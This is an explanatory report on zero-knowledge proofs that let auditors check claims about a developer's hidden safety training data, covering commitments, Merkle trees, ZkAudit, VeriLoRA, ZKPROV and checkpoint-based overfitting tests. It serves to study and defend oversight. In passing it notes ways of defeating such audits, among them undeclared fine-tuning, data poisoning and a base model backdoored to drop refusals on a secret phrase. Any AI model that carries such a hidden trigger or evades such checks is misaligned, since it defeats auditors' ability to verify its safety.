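# Zero-knowledge proofs about undisclosed safety training data, reward models and constitutions

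## What is committed, what is hidden and what is proved

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement about secret data is true, while revealing nothing else about the data. Cryptographers have studied such proofs since the 1980s. Over the past decade, newer schemes cut the size of a proof to kilobytes and the time to check it to milliseconds, which made the method practical for blockchains (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025, *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*). Researchers have since applied it to machine learning, where a company that trains a model (the developer) may want to convince an outside checker (the auditor) of some fact about its training material without handing the material over. This report covers proofs about the material that developers use to make a language model behave safely.

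### The hidden material

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. The resulting model will continue almost any text, including harmful text, and the developer then trains it further. Part of this training uses demonstrations, which pair a prompt, such as a request for help with a poison, with the answer the developer wants, such as a refusal. The model still learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), but the training loss now counts only the tokens of the answer, as *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains. The examples that teach refusals and other safe behaviour make up the safety set.

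A preference pair holds one prompt, two answers and a label for the better answer. Developers can train a model directly on these pairs or use them to build a reward model, a network that gives any answer a numerical score. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained then learns to write answers that score highly. A grader is any model or program that assigns reward, such as a reward model or a short script that checks whether code runs. A constitution is a written statement of principles that another model uses to write training examples or grade answers.

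The form of these objects greatly affects what can be proved about them. A program can count a dataset's entries, run a reward model on a question, or search a constitution for a sentence, but it cannot as easily determine what the sentence means.

Developers have several reasons to keep safety training data, reward models and constitutions secret, though not every reason applies to all three. Scaramuzza and colleagues write that regulators want transparency, but the artefacts that would provide it contain intellectual property and personal data, and disclosing them often conflicts with data-protection law or contracts. Good demonstrations and preference labels are expensive to collect and easy for competitors to copy, and some prompts may come from real users' conversations. Safety data can contain dangerous material. A dataset that teaches a model to refuse questions about nerve agents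 has to contain those questions, and a preference pair may include a dangerous answer that was rejected. Disclosure could also help attackers. A list of the tricks a developer trained against would help them find the ones it overlooked, and anyone with the reward model can keep searching for bad answers that it scores highly. A constitution contains no personal data or dangerous instructions, so the case for hiding it is weaker and rests on competition or the risk of helping attackers.

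Testing the finished model from outside, without examining the hidden material, may not be enough for an audit. Scaramuzza and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel engines to recognise a laboratory emissions test and run differently during it. The deception came to light in 2015.

Current disclosure laws require summaries of training data, not proofs. The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content on a fixed template. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary must cover every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning, but it need not give the exact mix of sources, and for synthetic data it need do little more than identify the models that generated it. Providers are to report in good faith.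 The Commission's AI Office may verify that they filled in the template correctly, but it does not check whether particular content went into a model. The office has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models on the market before 2 August 2025, the European Commission's *General FAQ* sets a deadline of 2 August 2027. The office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026, some of them to companies that had published no summary, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. California's AB 2013, whose first deadline was 1 January 2026, also requires a high-level summary of training datasets. Neither law requires a summary to state how many examples of a particular kind, such as refusals about nerve agents, a safety dataset contains.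 Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, is suing to stop the California law. The company argues, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, that the law compels speech, destroys the value of trade secrets and is unconstitutionally vague. A federal judge refused to block enforcement against the company while the case runs. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the company's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

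### Commitments and Merkle trees

A proof about a hidden object requires a commitment, which is a short value that the developer publishes and that ties the developer to one object. Without it, the developer could hear the claim first and then assemble a dataset to fit it. A commitment is *binding*, meaning the developer cannot later produce a different object that matches the same value, and *hiding*, meaning nobody can work out the object from the value.

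The simplest construction uses a hash function, which turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length, commonly 32 bytes. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. To commit to a text x, the developer picks a random string r and publishes H(r, x), the hash of the two together. The commitment is binding because the developer can't feasibly find a second input with the same hash. It is hiding because r is random and secret. Without r, an outsider could guess the text, hash the guess and compare it with the published hash, which might well work for a one-line training example. To open the commitment later, the developer reveals x and r, and anyone can check them by recomputing the hash.

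A commitment is useful because it lets an auditor choose a test after the developer has fixed what will be tested, an order known as commit-then-challenge. In the protocol of Liang and colleagues, for instance, the developer commits to a model's weights (the numbers set during training) before the auditor chooses the test sequences, so the developer cannot adjust the weights to suit the test. The commitment alone is not evidence of quality, since a developer can commit to an empty file.

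If the developer commits to a dataset with a single hash of the whole, it has to reveal everything to show that one example is in it. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing in pairs. For example, with eight training examples, x1 to x8, the developer hashes each one together with its own random string to get eight leaves, h1 to h8. It then hashes neighbouring leaves together, h1 with h2 to give h12, h3 with h4 to give h34, and so on, which leaves four values. Hashing those in pairs gives two, h1234 and h5678, and hashing these two together gives the root. The root is the commitment to the whole list, because a change to any example changes its leaf and every value above it, including the root.

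Suppose the developer wants to show that x3 is in the list. It gives the auditor x3, the random string r3 and three sibling hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor, who has held the root from the start, computes:

```
h3    = H(r3, x3)
h34   = H(h3, h4)
h1234 = H(h12, h34)
root  = H(h1234, h5678)
```

If the last line equals the published root, x3 is third in the list. The other seven examples stay hidden behind their hashes. The proof needs one sibling hash per level, so the number of hashes grows slowly as the list gets longer. Eight examples need three sibling hashes, and a million need about twenty, since 2 to the power of 20 is 1,048,576. Twenty hashes of 32 bytes take up 640 bytes.

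This calculation reveals x3 to the auditor, so it is not a zero-knowledge proof. The auditor also learns nothing from it about the other seven examples, so a claim about the whole list, such as "no example contains a home address", needs a check of every leaf. To keep x3 hidden, or to prove something about all the leaves at once, the developer has to do the hashing inside a zero-knowledge proof.

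### Predicates, witnesses and proofs

The developer proves a predicate, which is a yes-or-no property of the committed object, precise enough for a program to check. An example is "At least 2,000 examples carry the label 'biological weapons'." To prove a claim such as "The dataset teaches good judgement", somebody would first have to replace it with a test that a program can run, and the replacement may lose most of what the claim meant. Even the proof about labels relies on people having labelled the examples correctly, because the program only counts the labels.

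The public part of a proof, called the statement, contains the root of the tree and the predicate. The secret part, called the witness, contains the examples and their random strings. Proof systems rewrite the checking program as an arithmetic circuit, a long series of additions and multiplications modulo a large prime. In the notation of Scaramuzza and colleagues, the developer proves that it holds a secret w for which C(x, w) = true, where C is the circuit and x is the public input. Here the circuit recomputes the root from the examples, which ties the proof to the commitment, and evaluates the predicate on those same examples.

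The properties Liang and colleagues require of such a proof include *completeness*, *soundness* and *zero knowledge*. Suppose a developer claims that its dataset has at least 2,000 such examples. Completeness means that if the claim is true and the developer follows the protocol, it can always produce a proof that an honest auditor accepts. Soundness means that a developer with only 1,999 examples has a negligible chance of getting a proof accepted, however it departs from the protocol. Zero knowledge means that the auditor learns only that the count is at least 2,000, not whether it is 2,000 or 50,000.

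A hash compresses long inputs into 32 bytes, so for almost any root there is probably some list of examples, never seen by anyone, that has that root and satisfies the predicate. Proving only that a witness exists would therefore show very little. The systems in use give a stronger guarantee, that the developer knows a witness, and binding ensures that this witness is the dataset the developer committed to. Zero knowledge hides everything about the dataset except whether it satisfies the predicate, but that answer can itself reveal information. An auditor who could test any number of predicates could gradually reconstruct the dataset by checking for one sentence after another, so the parties have to agree on which predicates the auditor may test, and how many.

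### Three questions about any such proof

A valid proof shows only that the predicate is true of the committed object. People who care about a model's safety also want to know whether that object is linked to the released model's weights, and whether the predicate bears on how the model behaves.

A proof about a dataset's contents does not show that the developer trained the model on it. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla, 2024) lists three separate claims: that a dataset has certain statistical properties, that the developer trained the model on that dataset, and that the service answers its customers with that model. A training proof, which shows that given weights result from running a declared procedure on committed data, can establish the second claim, but the computation it requires rises steeply with the size of the model. Even if the developer reports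 one training run accurately, it may have carried out another that it did not declare. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, therefore treats checking that declared uses of computing power are accurate as a separate task from checking that there are no undeclared uses. For a safety dataset, the worry is that the developer fine-tunes the model again after the declared run and undoes some of the dataset's effect.

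A cryptographic proof about training data cannot show how the data affects the model's behaviour. Only experiments can connect the two. Baker and colleagues make the general point that, under a treaty, inspectors may verify beyond doubt that a model scores below some limit on a risk test, but a separate analysis is still needed to show that the limit serves the purpose of the rule. The gap is wider with training data, because the predicate describes what went into the model, while the concern is how the model behaves. An alternative is to prove something about the weights themselves. Liang and colleagues prove the loss that a committed model attains on the auditor's sequences. Their statement concerns the model directly and leaves out the training data, so the proof gives no information about any hidden dataset.

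A valid proof about a committed dataset may have nothing to do with the released model. In a hypothetical case, a developer commits to a safety set of 200,000 examples and proves that at least 2,000 of them carry the label "biological weapons" and pair the prompt with an answer that opens with a refusal. The claim is true, but the developer fine-tuned the released model on last year's safety set, and then on 30,000 undeclared examples of an assistant that does whatever its customers ask. The proof is still valid because it covers only the committed set and does not link that set to the model's weights.

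Suppose now that the developer used only the committed set, but its 2,000 examples are all copies of one English question about anthrax, with small changes of spelling. The copies satisfy the predicate, which only counts labels and checks opening words. A model trained on them might refuse that question but answer it when a user asks in Portuguese or inside a short story. It might also refuse in every case, and the count doesn't show which. The two faults need separate fixes. A training proof would show that the developer used the dataset, but the dataset could still be one copied question. A stricter predicate could require 2,000 distinct questions in several languages, but a dataset the developer never used could satisfy it too.

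Researchers outside the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, built the working systems among those named above. Policharla and his co-authors proved the training of a logistic regression, a far simpler model than a neural network, and Liang and colleagues timed the main operations of language models with up to 13 billion parameters. Neither group describes a frontier developer publishing a proof about its own safety data, reward model or constitution, but that is only weak evidence that no such proof exists.

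## How ZkAudit ties a claim about hidden data to the released model

A training proof can stop a developer from committing to one dataset and training its model on another. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) describe ZkAudit, a protocol that produces such proofs. They tested it on image classifiers and on a recommender system that predicts how a user will rate a film. They did not test it on a language model, though a developer could apply the same steps to a safety dataset.

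Waiwitlikhit and colleagues open with the example of a rightsholder who wants to know whether a company trained a model on her work. The company could publish its data, random seed and weights so that anyone could repeat the training, but this would reveal both the data and the model. It could show them to a third party instead, if both sides could find one they trusted. Or the two sides could use multi-party computation, which lets them compute jointly while keeping their data hidden from each other. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that a version secure against cheating might need 5 petabytes of traffic to train an eight-layer image network, which would cost $450,000 in cloud fees.

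### From committed data to committed weights

In ZkAudit the auditor knows the model's architecture (the type and size of its layers) but not its weights or training data. The first half of the protocol is a training proof:

1. The developer commits to every training example separately, sorts the commitments as a dictionary sorts words, and publishes the list.
2. A public source of random bits, which the developer does not control, sets the order in which training goes through the examples.
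3. The developer trains the model by stochastic gradient descent, one small batch of examples at a time, and makes zero-knowledge proofs that it computed each batch correctly.
4. It publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

A step of gradient descent turns the current weights w into new weights w':

```
w' = w - η · g(w, B)
```

B is the batch of examples, and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. The gradient g gives, for each weight, how much the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. To compute g, the program runs the model on the batch (the forward pass) and then works back through the layers (the backward pass). The proof for a step covers both passes and the change to the weights.

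The weights leaving each training step must also be the weights entering the next. If the developer trained on a batch of undeclared examples between steps 400 and 401, the weights entering step 401 would no longer match those leaving step 400, and the developer could not produce a valid proof linking the two steps.

In the second half of the protocol, the auditor sends a function F that takes the dataset and the final weights as inputs. The developer runs F and publishes the output with a proof that it ran F correctly. The proof recomputes the hash of the weights, which shows the auditor that F used the weights from the end of the training run. F can be any program, including a predicate, which returns yes or no. F could even print the training data, but Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that the developer may then decline to take part.

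This closes the gap in the earlier hypothetical, where the developer committed to a safety set of 200,000 examples but trained on last year's set. ZkAudit requires a chain of valid proofs from the committed set to the released weights, which that developer does not have.

The chain ends at a commitment to weights, which most customers never see. If the developer releases the weights, it can open the commitment so that anyone can check that the two match. If it only sells answers over the internet, it has to prove separately that those weights produced each answer. F can do this too, since it may run the model on a given input, but such proofs are slow for large models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares published performance figures and lists 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. It also lists a vendor's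 claim of 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model, taken from a blog post that was not peer reviewed.

### Training in whole numbers

Proof systems work with whole numbers modulo a prime, while developers normally train networks in floating point, the computer's version of scientific notation. ZkAudit therefore multiplies every number by a fixed scale factor and rounds the result to a whole number. The rounding needs care, because the learning rate makes each update tiny and a careless method can lose it altogether. Earlier provers, built only for the forward pass, rounded every division down. To prove that b is a/c rounded to the nearest whole number, ZkAudit checks instead that

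```
2a + c = 2c · b + r,   with 0 ≤ r < 2c
```

With a = 7 and c = 4, the left side is 18, which equals 8 · 2 + 2, so b = 2. Rounding down would give 1. Rounding down lowered the accuracy of three image models on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, by 9.6 to 11.3 percentage points.

A larger scale factor keeps more precision but slows the proof. Proving one gradient step of the image classifier MobileNet v2 on a single image took 47.5 seconds at a scale factor of 2^12 and 328.3 seconds at 2^15. Checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds in both cases.

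Waiwitlikhit and colleagues found that whole-number training was slightly less accurate than ordinary floating-point training on photographs of 23 skin diseases (38.5% against 39.0%), flowers (79.7% against 80.4%) and cars (49.8% against 50.4%). The recommender showed no measurable loss. Any loss carries over to the released model, because the proof covers only the whole-number run. A developer cannot train in floating point and attach the proof afterwards, since the two runs end at slightly different weights.

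Waiwitlikhit and colleagues carried out the full training but estimated the cost of proving it from cloud rental prices. By that estimate, proving the training of an image classifier within one percentage point of ordinary accuracy could cost as little as $282. They expected folding, a technique that merges many repetitions of the same computation into one proof, to cut costs at least tenfold, but had not implemented it.

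### What the audits checked

In the copyright audit, F uses a feature extractor to compare numerical features of each training image with those of the rightsholder's picture. The proof shows that no training image is similar by this measure. On the flower dataset, which has 1,020 training images, this cost $108, or about ten cents an image. The audit could miss a copy whose extracted features differ too much from the original's. A search of a safety training set for a forbidden kind of example would have the same weakness.

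The censorship audit concerns a recommender that may be quietly pushing an item down its rankings. F draws a random sample of other items and estimates where the suspect item ranks among them. Getting within 5 percentage points of the true position took 600 samples and cost $0.42, while getting within 1 point took 14,979 samples and cost $10.59. These sample sizes match the Hoeffding bound at 90% confidence, which requires ln(2/δ) / (2n²) samples for an error n and a failure chance δ. The actual errors were 1.1 and 0.1 points.

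The counterfactual audit tests how the model would have behaved if its training had been different. The developer trains twice, once with changed data or settings, proves both runs and compares the results. For the film recommender, this cost $8,456, mostly for the two training proofs. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare this with the $13 million that an average S&P 500 company pays for a financial audit, but the comparison favors ZkAudit because a company of that size would run far larger models.

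The counterfactual audit may be the most useful of the three for safety data. The other two describe the training set or the finished model, but a developer that trained with and without its safety set, and proved both runs, could show how much the set changed the refusal rate. The ZkAudit work did not include this experiment, which would double a cost that is already high for language models.

### Use and exclusive use

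A proof that a developer used one dataset does not rule out its use of other data, such as the 30,000 undeclared examples in the earlier hypothetical case. A proof of inclusion, which the newer system ZKPROV aims to provide, may be enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether training included an approved dataset. Proving that certain data was absent also requires showing that the commitment covers all the training data. The copyright audit, for example, would be worthless if the company also trained on a second folder of images outside the commitment.

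A complete chain of step proofs does establish that only committed examples were used in training between the chain's first and last sets of weights, because every change to the weights has a proof that it was computed from those examples. *ZKBoost* (2026), which applies training proofs to models made of decision trees, defines the guarantee formally. Under this definition, anyone who produces a valid proof must know a dataset and a model that the declared algorithm derives from it.

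The definition allows the developer to train any number of other models. The declared run alone produces the released weights, but the other runs can still influence them indirectly. For example, a developer could train a second model on undeclared documents and have it write the examples that go into the committed set. The claim of exclusive use would still be true, even though the undeclared documents had shaped every example.

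Even a proof that the safety set was used in training can be meaningless if the developer controls the training settings. If the learning rate η were set to zero, the program would process the whole set and generate valid proofs without changing the weights. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) assumes that both sides agree beforehand on the number of steps, the optimisation algorithm and the learning rates. An auditor of a safety set would have to insist on such an agreement and check the settings before accepting them.

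### Starting weights, random seed and order

Whether a proof establishes exclusive use depends on the starting weights. A developer could train a model on undeclared data and then present its weights as random starting weights. A short training run at a low learning rate would hardly change that model, and the proof of the run would be valid. ZkAudit allows training to start only from random weights or from a public pretrained model. For the random weights to be trustworthy, the developer should not be able to choose the seed (the number from which a program generates all its random choices).

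Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, object to existing training proofs on this ground, that a developer who picks the seed can bias the model while running the algorithm correctly. The developer could train with a thousand seeds and release a model whose faults the audit misses. They instead prove that the committed model is within a certain distance of the mathematically best model for the committed data, without proving the training run. This works for convex problems, such as logistic regression, where any point with the lowest loss in its neighbourhood also has the lowest loss overall. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the developer of a language model still has to prove the run and take the seed from public randomness.

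The order of the examples matters because each training step starts from the weights the previous one left. A developer could put all its refusals first and let 100,000 other examples weaken their effect. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues cite a subtler attack, in which the order of the data undetectably changes a model's behaviour on particular inputs. Their defence is to have the developer, when it commits to the data, also commit to using randomness that does not exist yet.

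Where no public source of randomness is available, ZkAudit takes the random bits from the root of a Merkle tree over the committed examples. This version looks weaker because the developer chooses the random strings inside its commitments and can redraw one of them to get a new root, and therefore a new order. Moving one chosen example to the end of a list of 10,000 would take about 10,000 attempts, which is a trivial amount of hashing. The developer could not choose the entire order this way, because there are far too many possible orders.

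ZkAudit offers no protection against data poisoning, in which somebody plants manipulated examples in the dataset. The proof then shows that the developer trained faithfully on the poisoned data. The auditor also needs assurance that the data came from where the developer claims and that the developer correctly converted it into the model's input format. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues suggest separate proofs for both. For a safety dataset, the conversion includes splitting the text into tokens and marking which tokens belong to the answer. If the developer marked the wrong ones, the model could learn to write harmful questions instead of refusing them.

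### Cost on larger models

A full training proof takes more computation the longer the run, because every step adds a forward pass, a backward pass and an update. Three systems besides ZkAudit show what researchers have achieved so far.

zkDL, the system that Sun and colleagues built, proves a batch update of an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters in under a second, with 64 examples in the batch. The difficulty it addresses is ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and that a circuit of additions and multiplications cannot express directly. In zkDL the developer supplies the absolute value and the sign of each number as extra secret inputs, and the circuit checks that they fit. These inputs also free the proof from the order in which training happened. The prover can stack similar operations from different layers and steps and prove them together.

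*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, which takes 15 minutes per iteration on VGG-11, an image network that also has 10 million parameters, with 16 examples in a batch. After each iteration, Kaizen merges the new proof with all the earlier ones, so the auditor receives a single 1.63-megabyte proof and checks it in 130 milliseconds, however long the training run. zkDL and Kaizen are not fully comparable despite the equal parameter counts, because VGG-11 applies each of its filters at many positions in an image and merging the proofs adds work.

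Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that neither zkDL nor Kaizen implements softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. Language models use softmax in every attention layer and to choose each next token, so neither system could prove a language model's training without an extension.

VeriLoRA is a system for language models, which Liao, Wang and colleagues, in *VeriLoRA*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. It proves low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weight matrix W frozen and learns a small correction to it:

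```
W' = W + B · A
```

The matrix B is tall and narrow, and A is short and wide. If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A with an inner width of 8 hold 65,536 in total. VeriLoRA trains such a correction for one matrix in each layer. The gradient still has to pass through the whole model, so the proof covers the forward and backward passes through every layer. For softmax and similar functions, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table of correct values.

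Liao and colleagues timed the proof of a single training step on one example, using one 80-gigabyte A100 graphics processor. The proof took 122 seconds for a 3-billion-parameter model and 249 seconds for the slower of two 13-billion-parameter models. Committing to the models' weights took another 156 to 554 seconds, but the frozen weights need to be committed only once. They describe the proof as about a thousand times slower than the training step, but their figures for the 3-billion-parameter model, 122 seconds against 0.89, give a ratio of about 140.

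Xia and colleagues, one of whom also worked on VeriLoRA, later measured the system again. A step on a 13-billion-parameter model with an input of 2,048 tokens took 327 seconds and needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte processor has. They also found that checking took 14% to 31% as long as proving, compared with about 1.5% in the original measurements.

The last column of the table extrapolates each reported time to a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps. None of these researchers reports a proof for such a run.

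| System | Source | Model | What one proof covers | Reported proving time | 1,000 steps (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit | Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | MobileNet v2, image classifier | One gradient step on one image | 328 s at the finest precision | 3.8 days |
| zkDL | Sun and colleagues | 8-layer network, 10 million parameters | One update on 64 examples | Under 1 s | Under 17 minutes |
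| Kaizen | Abbaszadeh and colleagues | VGG-11, 10 million parameters | One iteration on 16 examples, merged with all earlier ones | 15 minutes | 10.4 days |
| VeriLoRA | Liao and colleagues | Language models, 3 to 13 billion parameters | One LoRA step on one example | 122–249 s, plus commitments | 1.4–2.9 days |

The figure for VeriLoRA of less than three days on one processor, which a company that trains language models could afford, assumes one example per step. With 64 examples per step, or 64,000 in total, the proof for the slower 13-billion-parameter model would take about 185 days on one processor if the time grows in proportion. Once the training is finished, the developer could probably prove different steps on different processors at the same time, and 64 processors would bring the elapsed time back to about three days. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a much shorter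 time of 16.8 seconds for a LoRA step over 2,048 tokens, or 4.7 hours for 1,000 steps. According to Xia and colleagues, that work used two to four processors and did not report the model's size.

VeriLoRA would not fit every safety run, even at an acceptable price. It proves corrections to selected matrices, so a developer that updates all its weights during safety training would need a different proof. It also assumes the plain gradient step shown earlier, but language-model developers commonly use optimisers such as AdamW, which keep running averages of past gradients. The proof would have to cover those averages too. ZkAudit uses public randomness to choose each batch, while VeriLoRA's protocol has the developer sample it from the training set and includes no such step.

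### What the base model already learned

A proof of fine-tuning starts from the base model that pretraining produced. ZkAudit requires this model to be public, so anyone can download and test it, though its weights do not show what it was trained on. VeriLoRA keeps the base model secret. The developer commits to its weights, and the proof treats them as given, without evidence of their origin.

A developer could then prove that it fine-tuned the model only on the committed safety set, even though the model had already learned from trillions of words of pretraining text. Some of that text may have explained how to make a nerve agent, or somebody may have trained the base model to drop its refusals when a prompt contains a secret phrase. The proof would still be valid, because it covers only the fine-tuning.

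The commitment to the base model still stops the developer from substituting another base model later. An auditor could also use an F that runs the committed base model on chosen questions and compares its answers with those of the finished model. This could reveal how fine-tuning changed the answers to those questions, but it could not find a secret phrase that the auditor did not try.

To show that the whole model was trained only on the specified data, a proof would also have to cover pretraining. Xia and colleagues measured 327 seconds for a LoRA step on 2,048 tokens. At that rate, a pretraining corpus of 2 trillion tokens would take about 10,000 years on one processor, and full training would take longer because it updates every weight. For runs of that size, a developer might prove only a random sample of the steps.

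## How ZKPROV proves that an audited dataset was included

Proving every training step takes so much computation that some researchers have tried to show what a model was trained on without proving any steps. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) presents a system meant to show that a language model was trained on a dataset approved by an outside authority. In its example, a doctor asks a model about the life expectancy of a hospital's breast cancer patients and wants to know that the model learned from that hospital's own records. The same idea could apply to a safety dataset. An auditing firm or a government institute would read and sign the examples, and the developer would then prove to customers that the model was trained on those examples without revealing them.

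This is a claim of inclusion only, so the developer may have used any amount of other data as well.

### From a signature to a proof

ZKPROV relies on a digital signature, a value that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The setup has four steps:

1. The authority builds a tree of hashes over the dataset, similar to a Merkle tree. It combines the root with topic labels and an identifier, and signs this description.
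2. The developer checks the signature and fine-tunes a base model with weights W0 on the dataset, which gives new weights W. For each layer it records the change, ΔW = W - W0.
3. For each layer, the developer generates a vector v of random-looking numbers, multiplies it with the weight change entry by entry, and adds up the results to get a single number B.
4. It publishes commitments to the base weights, the weight changes, the values of B, the description and the signature.

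Suppose a layer has only three weights, which training changed by 3, -1 and 2, and v is (5, 7, 4). Then

```
B = 3 · 5 + (-1) · 7 + 2 · 4 = 16
```

In practice the arithmetic runs over about 2^254 possible values, so B works as a fingerprint of the weight change: two different changes would almost never give the same B under a random v.

When a user sends a prompt, the developer picks the dataset whose labels fit it best and answers with the model trained on that dataset. It then hashes the prompt, the answer and the commitment to the description together, and proves four statements:

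- The authority's signature on the committed description is valid.
- The developer generated each v by the agreed rule and computed each B correctly.
- In every layer, ΔW equals W - W0.
- The hash belongs to this description, prompt and answer, so nobody can reuse the proof for another conversation.

Namazi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on 800 biomedical questions and ran the proofs on a MacBook Air. They report that producing a proof took 843 milliseconds for 8 layers and 1,450 for 32, and that checking it took 428 and 1,055 milliseconds. These timings warrant some caution. The 8-layer test covered 800,000 parameters, about 0.01% of the model's eight billion. They list the same timings for 8, 16 and 32 layers as for one, two and three datasets. When they compare ZKPROV with other systems, they give a proving time of 122 seconds and don't explain the difference.

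### What the four statements leave out

Even 122 seconds would be remarkably fast for a proof about a whole training run. The proofs take so little time because none of the four statements is about training. Suppose a developer obtains the authority's signature on an excellent safety set, then fine-tunes the base model on something else instead. It can still use the valid signature and the weight change to compute v and B and prove all four statements. If it skipped the fine-tuning altogether, ΔW and B would be zero and the proofs would still be valid.

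The fingerprint v doesn't prevent this. It is supposed to depend on the approved dataset, but the developer computes it from the random strings inside its own commitments to the description and the signature. Namazi and colleagues reason that generating the right v requires the signed description, but the authority has already given that to the cheating developer. The statement about ΔW is also weaker than it looks. The developer publishes commitments to W0 and ΔW but not to W, so W = W0 + ΔW always satisfies the statement.

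Namazi and colleagues formally prove soundness, but they define forgery narrowly. An attacker succeeds only by getting a proof accepted for a description that the authority never signed, so a developer who has a real signature but trained the model on other data does not count as a forger. Namazi and colleagues also claim a property called dataset exposure binding, under which a valid proof implies that the dataset influenced the weights. They treat this property as part of soundness and do not prove it separately, and the zero weight change is a counterexample to it.

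The proof also has two smaller gaps. First, the developer proves that it hashed the answer, but not that the committed weights produced it, so the answer could come from another model. Second, the description stays hidden inside its commitment and the four statements don't test its labels, so a user learns only that the authority signed some dataset, which might be about cooking rather than safety. An authority could fix this second gap by reserving one signing key for safety datasets.

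ZKPROV does establish that the developer holds an approved dataset's signed description and has committed to some weight change. Namazi and colleagues suggest combining it with Kaizen, the training proof for image networks, and with a separate system that proves a model's answers. That combination could supply the missing links, but it would bring back the heavy computation that ZKPROV was designed to avoid. The authority's signature is the part of ZKPROV worth keeping. A training proof like ZkAudit's starts from a root that the developer chose, and the authority's signature on that root would show that someone independent had read the data it commits to.

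### Looking up each example in an approved set

A signature covers a whole dataset, but an auditor might want to know which of a developer's training examples came from the approved set. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis at TU Delft, describes a protocol for determining this for much simpler models. In its example, a bank suspects that a fintech company trained a credit-scoring model on stolen customer records. The bank can't show the records to an auditor without risking a breach of data-protection law.

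The protocol uses zero-knowledge sets, which Micali, Rabin and Kilian invented. With an ordinary Merkle tree, the owner can prove that an item is in a list, but proving that an item is absent could require opening every leaf. A zero-knowledge set gives every possible item a fixed place in a tree. Sharma uses a depth of 128, which gives 2^128 places, nearly all empty. The owner builds only the occupied branches and the points where empty branches begin. To prove that an item is present or absent, the owner opens the path to its place and shows either the item or an empty place. Neither proof reveals anything about the other items.

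The bank publishes the root of its set before training. The company commits to its own training data and, after training, proves each step of gradient descent for a linear or logistic regression. The auditor then checks every training example against the bank's set. On a public dataset of credit card customers, the training proof took up to about 3 seconds per step, and each lookup added 4.5 milliseconds and 20 kilobytes, regardless of the size of the bank's set. Sharma tested mixtures of the bank's records and other records in different proportions, and the protocol identified all the bank's records with no false matches.

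The lookups would be practical for a language model's safety data, since 200,000 examples would take 15 minutes and 4 gigabytes at those rates. The result would be more useful than a claim of inclusion alone, because the auditor could count the approved and unapproved examples. An authority could also publish the root of a set of forbidden examples and require the developer to prove that it used none of them, although changing one comma in an example would defeat that check.

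The company commits to its data twice, by column for the training proof and by row for the lookups, but the protocol doesn't prove that both commitments hold the same data. Sharma calls this the most important problem for future work. A company could train on the stolen records and submit innocent ones for the lookups. With a safety set, a developer could likewise submit approved examples for the lookups while training on others.

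The lookup also needs the bank and the company to compute the same commitment for the same record, so each commitment presumably can't include a fresh secret random string. Without one, short examples would be open to guessing. The risk is smaller for a row of 23 financial figures than for a one-line question about anthrax.

### Looking for temporary overfitting

Before these systems existed, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tried a statistical approach in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). A model usually predicts its training text slightly better than similar text it has not seen. They found that this advantage is largest just after the model trains on a passage and then fades. If a developer saves copies of the weights (checkpoints) during training, an auditor can look for the advantage at the point where the developer says it used the data.

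They measure the advantage for an example d and weights W as

```
M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples - loss on d
```

A higher value means the model predicts d unusually well. The auditor computes M at the checkpoints before and after the training segment that supposedly contained d, and looks for a jump.

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, M for each segment's data peaked at the checkpoint right after that segment. The pattern disappeared when they compared the checkpoints with a false order of the data. They found the same peak in the Pythia models, a public series whose exact training order is known, and it was clearer at 1 billion parameters than at 70 million.

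The method can also estimate how much of the declared data a developer left out. The auditor sets a threshold so that 10% of held-out examples have jumps below it. If the developer skipped a segment entirely, about 10% of its examples should also fall below the threshold, because they are effectively held-out text too. Far fewer should if the developer used the whole segment. So if 3% fall below, the developer skipped at most about 30% of the segment. In tests where Choi and colleagues left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment, the estimate consistently separated these cases from honest training, using only 1% of the data. A high value doesn't prove cheating, because the estimate is an upper limit, but the auditor can use it to choose which segments to retrain and compare.

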